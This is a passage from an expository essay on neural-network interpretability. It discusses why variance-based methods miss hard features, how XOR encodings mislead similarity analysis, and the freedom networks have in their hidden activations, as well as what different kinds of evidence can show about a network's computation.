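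As an alternative, Fel and colleagues propose that the activations of a patch are a sum of several mixtures. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, to "brown" among colours and to "fluffy" among textures. Self-attention gives some reason to expect this. Each attention head outputs a weighted average, which must lie within the region enclosed by the vectors it averages, and the network adds the heads' outputs together. A concept would then be a bounded region around a typical example. If this is right, pushing the activations far enough along a "rabbit" direction would give activations that the network never produces on real pictures, rather than a more typical rabbit.

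## Networks whose computation is known in advance

Nobody can check a dictionary of DINOv2's features against a correct list, because nobody knows exactly what DINOv2 computes. Researchers can instead train small networks on tasks they have designed. They then know which properties of the input a network must work out, and can test whether the usual methods find them.

### An easy property and a hard one

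Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to report two properties of a list through separate outputs:

$$\text{easy} = A, \qquad \text{hard} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The easy property is the value of one entry, $A$. The hard one is whether the sum of four other entries is odd. Changing any one of the four reverses the answer, so no single entry helps predict it. The remaining 27 entries are noise. By the end of training, the networks predicted both properties with perfect accuracy on new lists.

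The researchers then looked at the last hidden layer, from which the output units compute both answers in the same way. They measured how much of the variation in its activations each property explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for one input, $\bar h$ is its average over all inputs, and $\hat h$ is the best prediction of $h$ from the value of the property alone. *Representation biases*, a follow-up essay by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

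A layer can represent a property accurately even if that property explains little of the variance in the layer's activations. Suppose one unit's activation is 3 above or below its average depending on the easy property, and another's is 1 above or below depending on the hard one. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy property explains 90% of the variance and the hard one 10%. The next layer can still recover both properties exactly, and it can give the second unit a larger weight to make up for its weaker signal.

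However, methods that look for large signals will miss the hard property. Principal component analysis, a common way to simplify activations, keeps the directions with the most variance. When the researchers kept only the top two, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy property but no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four directions. A plot of the top two shows two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy property, which wrongly suggests that the network computes nothing else.

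Lampinen and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to have the same problem, because their training rewards them for reconstructing large signals. A dictionary that left out the hard property could still explain about 95% of the variation. The DINOv2 dictionary leaves up to 12% unexplained, so it could be missing a feature of this kind.

The researchers also checked that the network uses these faint signals. For each property, they took the difference between the activations predicted when it is present and when it is absent, and added or subtracted multiples of it. They could reverse every answer about one property this way, and answers about the other changed only when they made an extremely large change. The hard property needed a smaller change than the easy one.

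Part of the gap comes from the order in which networks learn the properties. They learn the easy one first, and training them on the hard one first narrowed the gap, although the easy one still dominated. Properties present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. The strength of a feature therefore depends partly on how the network was trained. With some training procedures that randomly switch off units, however, the hard property ended up slightly stronger than the easy one.

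In another experiment, each network classified the colour, texture and shape of objects in computer-generated pictures. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly and ResNets represented shape most strongly, although both types learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Since every network had to classify all three properties, the strength of a feature was a poor guide to what the network could do with it.

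### Two ways to compute "exactly one"

Learning order explains only part of the gap. A hard property can also be encoded in several ways, which spreads its signal over more directions. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with exclusive or (XOR), which InceptionV1's dog-head circuit partly resembles.

Suppose networks A and B must output "yes" if a picture contains an ear or a wheel but not both. Network A has one unit for "neither" and one for "both", and outputs "yes" if both units are inactive. Network B has one unit for "ear only" and one for "wheel only", and outputs "yes" if either is active. Network C must instead give separate outputs for the ear and the wheel. The table shows the activations of each network's two units.

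| Picture contains | Exactly one? | A: neither, both | B: ear only, wheel only | C: ear, wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ear | Yes | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Wheel | Yes | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Ear and wheel | No | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B always give the same answer, but they discard different information. A's units respond the same way to an ear as to a wheel, and B's respond the same way to an empty picture as to one with both, so no formula can convert either network's activations into the other's. The yes-or-no answer explains only a third of the variance in A's activations, and the rest comes from the difference between "neither" and "both".

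Representational similarity analysis compares two systems much as the EEG study of textures did, by correlating how different their activations are for each pair of pictures. Here the difference is the sum of squared differences between activations. Four of the six pairs have a difference of 1 in all three networks, so only the other two matter:

| Pair of pictures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
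| Nothing, and ear with wheel | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ear, and wheel | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation between A and B is −1, the lowest possible value, although they compute the same thing. The correlation between A and C is 0, so the analysis rates A as more similar to C, which has a different task, than to B.

The same kind of error occurs with trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues describe comparisons with five networks for each combination of properties. Networks trained on an easy and a hard property looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard properties resembled one another less than they resembled networks that computed only easy properties of the same inputs.

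Researchers can correct for this if they know what to look for. The 2024 experiments also measured the variance explained by every pattern of the four entries behind the hard property, which covers any way of encoding it. This measurement removed the gap when the networks had learned the hard property first. But the researchers could list the patterns only because they knew which entries mattered, and nobody knows that for an ordinary image classifier.

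### Computing on encrypted numbers

In all of these examples, someone who knew the task could still find the feature. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that even this isn't guaranteed. It is a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. A simplified version of a scheme that Marten van Dijk and others published in 2010 shows the principle. Choose a secret odd number $p$, and encrypt a bit $m$, which is 0 or 1, as

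$$c = m + 2r + pq$$

where $r$ and $q$ are random whole numbers and $2r$ is small compared with $p$. To decrypt $c$, divide it by $p$ and look at the remainder. If it is odd, the bit was 1.

Suppose $p = 101$, and 1 means that a picture contains an ear. With $r = 3$ and $q = 7$, a 1 becomes 714. With $r = 5$ and $q = 4$, another 1 becomes 415. With $r = 2$ and $q = 9$, a 0 becomes 913. Adding two encrypted numbers gives the exclusive or of their bits, and multiplying them gives AND:

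- 714 + 415 = 1,129, which leaves a remainder of 18. This is even, so the result is 0.
- 714 × 415 = 296,310, which leaves a remainder of 77. This is odd, so the result is 1.

With these two operations, a program can in principle compute anything a digital circuit can. The random part grows at each step, so complete schemes need a way to control it. Someone without the key who searched for an ear detector would find only numbers such as 714, 415 and 913, with no visible link to ears, even though the computation would depend on the ear throughout.

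There is no evidence that image classifiers learn anything like this. Such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar limits push trained networks towards simpler formats. A classifier's final scores are also weighted sums of activations, so the evidence for each label has to be in a readable form by the last hidden layer. But the example does show that failing to find a feature doesn't prove that the network computes without it.

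### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with the same outputs but very different hidden units. These networks draw pictures instead of classifying them. Each takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre as input, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the researchers could see all of its outputs at once. They could also draw each hidden unit's activations as a picture.

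One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and a program made new ones by randomly changing the weights and connections of the networks that produced the parents. One line of descent led to a network that draws a skull. A second network had the same layout of units but started from random weights and was trained in the usual way to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures are effectively identical.

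In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show disorderly patterns, and the two halves match only in the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas such changes in the trained network just distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other.

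The trained network might be just as orderly along directions that combine several units, as in the rotated layer of AlexNet. The researchers tried another set of directions and still found disorder. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the units are divided up, and again only the bred network's picture varied in meaningful ways. These results make it unlikely that a simple rotation would reveal order in the trained network, but a more complicated encoding could still be orderly.

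The comparison is also somewhat uneven. Picbreeder's visitors kept breeding from pictures with interesting offspring, which favours networks whose weights control meaningful changes, whereas ordinary training rewards only the finished picture. The paper examines three such pictures, and none of the networks is a classifier. It shows that orderly and disorderly networks can produce the same output, and that ordinary training produced the disorderly kind in these cases. Kumar and colleagues say it is a hypothesis that large networks are also disorderly.

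Such a difference can matter later even if it makes no difference to the outputs now. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of a network that computes the absolute value of a number:

$$y = k\,\big(\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)\big), \qquad k = 1$$

If further training on positive numbers raises the slope from 1 to 1.1 by changing $k$, the slope for negative numbers changes to match. A network trained from scratch usually has no shared weight like $k$. Its units affect the outputs for positive and negative numbers in unrelated ways, so training on positive numbers can distort the outputs for negative ones.

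Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks to produce a slightly different pattern on one part of their input and then to return to the original, and measured how much this damaged their output on the rest of the input. Networks with an orderly structure, including ones from Picbreeder, forgot substantially less. This advantage can disappear if the new pattern is too different, such as a much steeper slope, because training may then break the shared structure. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to produce orderly networks directly by adding a term to the training error that favours regular patterns in the hidden units.

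### Activations in the shape of an elephant

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out mathematically how much freedom hidden activations have when the output is fixed. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no cut-off at zero, so the output is $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$. For any matrix $Q$ that has an inverse,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

An engineer can therefore transform the hidden activations with $Q$ and adjust the next layer to undo the change. Braun and colleagues describe all the solutions, which can also differ in how they treat parts of the input that don't affect the answer. The hidden activations can be almost anything. In one solution to a task about items in a hierarchy, the points representing the items form the outline of an elephant.

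The same is true of networks with the usual cut-off. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until its activations on 1,024 training pictures, displayed as one large image, looked like two elephants. The network still gave every training picture the same label as before.

Two networks can also have identical hidden activations but different outputs, since the next layer may use those activations differently. In simulations with the linear networks, Braun and colleagues predicted one network's activations from a weighted sum of another's, the method researchers also use to compare networks with neurons. How well this worked depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same thing.

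An engineer can build such solutions, but ordinary training may not find them. Braun and colleagues therefore asked what would favour activations that reflect the task. They found that resistance to noise in the weights does, while good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the input do not. For example, a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output can copy its input with the weights 1 and 1, or with 10 and 0.1. If each weight has a random error with variance 0.01 and the input is 1, the variance of the output error is about 0.02 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, because the larger hidden activation magnifies errors in the second weight.

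In all the solutions of the linear network that best resist noise in the weights, the same inputs have activations similar to each other. Training that favours small weights can have a related effect. This is a good reason to expect the activations of ordinary networks to reflect their tasks, as the digit network's did before the researchers rearranged it. But even the best solutions can still differ by a rotation, so noise resistance doesn't explain why a feature would have its own unit.

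### From the same task to the same concepts

Many people infer from a classifier's success that it must use human concepts. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets out the inference in four steps:

1. Neural networks can do tasks that only people could do before.
2. People rely on concepts to do these tasks.
3. To do the same tasks, networks must have developed the same concepts.
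4. The networks store these concepts in identifiable places, such as single units.

Freiesleben accepts that networks perform well but rejects the "must" in the third step. A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes could use the shapes that define the two classes, or other features that people also rely on, such as shoelaces. It could also use a typical texture that people ignore, or incidental features of the data set, such as the background. If each of these predicts the labels, the network can give the right answers using any one of them.

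He therefore looks for evidence of which features networks use. Engineers can reuse a trained network's layers for new tasks, so its features can't all be specific to one data set. Concept activation vectors suggest that some of the features are human concepts, and adversarial examples show that others are not. He concludes that networks probably learn both kinds, and speculates that most useful features are ones people don't use. The skull networks and the exclusive-or networks support a stronger form of his objection to the third step, because they show that even identical answers don't require identical features.

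On the fourth step, Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing the part must eliminate the concept's role in the prediction. He argues that research on single units has mostly provided evidence for the first condition, and that this evidence is weak.

Lampinen and colleagues use a similar criterion. A network represents a property only if researchers can reliably read the property from its activations and changing those activations changes its behaviour in the expected way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a version based on work by Harding, which also requires that the network be able to misrepresent the property. For example, copying the activations for "wheel" into the processing of a picture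 without wheels should make the network more likely to treat the picture as if it had a wheel.

Decodability alone is a weak requirement, because a program could calculate from network C's activations whether a picture contains exactly one of the two things, even though C never does. The hard property in the list experiment meets both requirements, although it explains only 5% of the variance. The snow detector and the other three main ski resort units in VGG-16 come close to meeting Freiesleben's conditions, but a full test would also check whether the network loses the ability to use snow in every scene where snow matters.

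These conditions are about what a network represents. The levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 separate this from the other things one might want to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks:

- **The computational level** is what the system computes and why, such as assigning the right label to a photograph.
- **The algorithmic level** is how it does so, including both the representations and the steps that transform them.
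- **The implementation level** is the physical realisation, which for a network means multiplications by known weights on a computer chip.

Researchers know the lowest level of a network almost completely, and they can learn about the highest from the network's outputs. Reasoning belongs to the middle level, which consists of representations and the steps that use them. Eye and ear detectors are evidence only about the representations. The counting and arrangement classifiers have the same detectors but use them differently.

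Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It can produce the same outputs as the network, or its intermediate steps can match the network's. A description of network B would reproduce network A's outputs perfectly but get its intermediate steps wrong.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

The correct answers that networks A and B give on the four pictures are consistent with either procedure. Network A has a unit that responds to "both", so this information is available in the network. Switching the unit off makes A answer "yes" to a picture with an ear and a wheel, which shows that A uses the information.

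Outputs can also tell the two apart, if researchers choose an unusual input. Suppose the pictures show an ear and a wheel so faintly that each counts as 0.5, and the units work as follows:

$$y_A = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - e - w) - \max(0,\, e + w - 1)$$

$$y_B = \max(0,\, e - w) + \max(0,\, w - e)$$

Here $e$ is the strength of the ear and $w$ that of the wheel. Both formulas give the right answer for all four ordinary pictures. For the faint ear and wheel, A gives 1 and B gives 0. If A worked like B, it would also give 0, so this one result rules that out. It doesn't prove that A has units for "neither" and "both", because other procedures could also give 1.

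Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues defend this use of behaviour in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). They accept that many algorithms can solve the same task, but object to treating the study of behaviour as an inferior alternative to looking inside the network. Researchers can carefully design tests to look for unexpected answers in unusual cases, patterns in how a network fails, and other signs of a particular algorithm. The tests with shuffled photographs and visual anagrams check whether a network uses the arrangement of parts.

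Some differences between networks cannot be detected with any test image. Braun and colleagues' transformed linear networks give the same output for every possible input, so only their activations, weights or responses to interventions can distinguish them. Interventions can also miss features, because researchers usually intervene on ones they have already found. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contributions of others, so that one mechanism among several looks like the only one.

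Features can help narrow down the possible procedures even when they don't settle which one a network uses. If we find that A uses a unit for "both", we can rule out B's procedure for A. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that the easy features found by the usual methods are real and affect the answer. Two networks that look alike because they share an easy feature therefore do share part of their computation.

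How much a feature helps explain a network's computation depends on which explanations are still possible. Finding an ear detector doesn't distinguish the counting classifier from the arrangement classifier, because either could contain one. Finding that a layer contains no information about position would be far more useful. If everything the network uses has to pass through that layer, later layers can't check the arrangement. But it is difficult to establish that information is absent, as both the faint hard property and the encryption example show.

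Braun and colleagues found that in the solutions most resistant to noise in the weights, the training data alone determine which inputs have similar activations. This gives the defender only limited support, because a researcher who finds this pattern in a network learns that its activations reflect the task, but could have predicted the pattern from the training data without examining the network.

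Researchers may also miss the features they most need to find. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, networks saw pictures of three objects and had to report properties of one object and whether the other two matched. In the last pooling layer, the properties of the single object explained more variance than the relations between the other two, though the difference had mostly disappeared by the last hidden layer. The experiment tested whether objects matched, not where they were, but if a spatial relation such as "ears above eyes" explains similarly little variance in an image classifier, a researcher could find the eye and ear detectors, miss the relation, and wrongly conclude that the network only counts parts.
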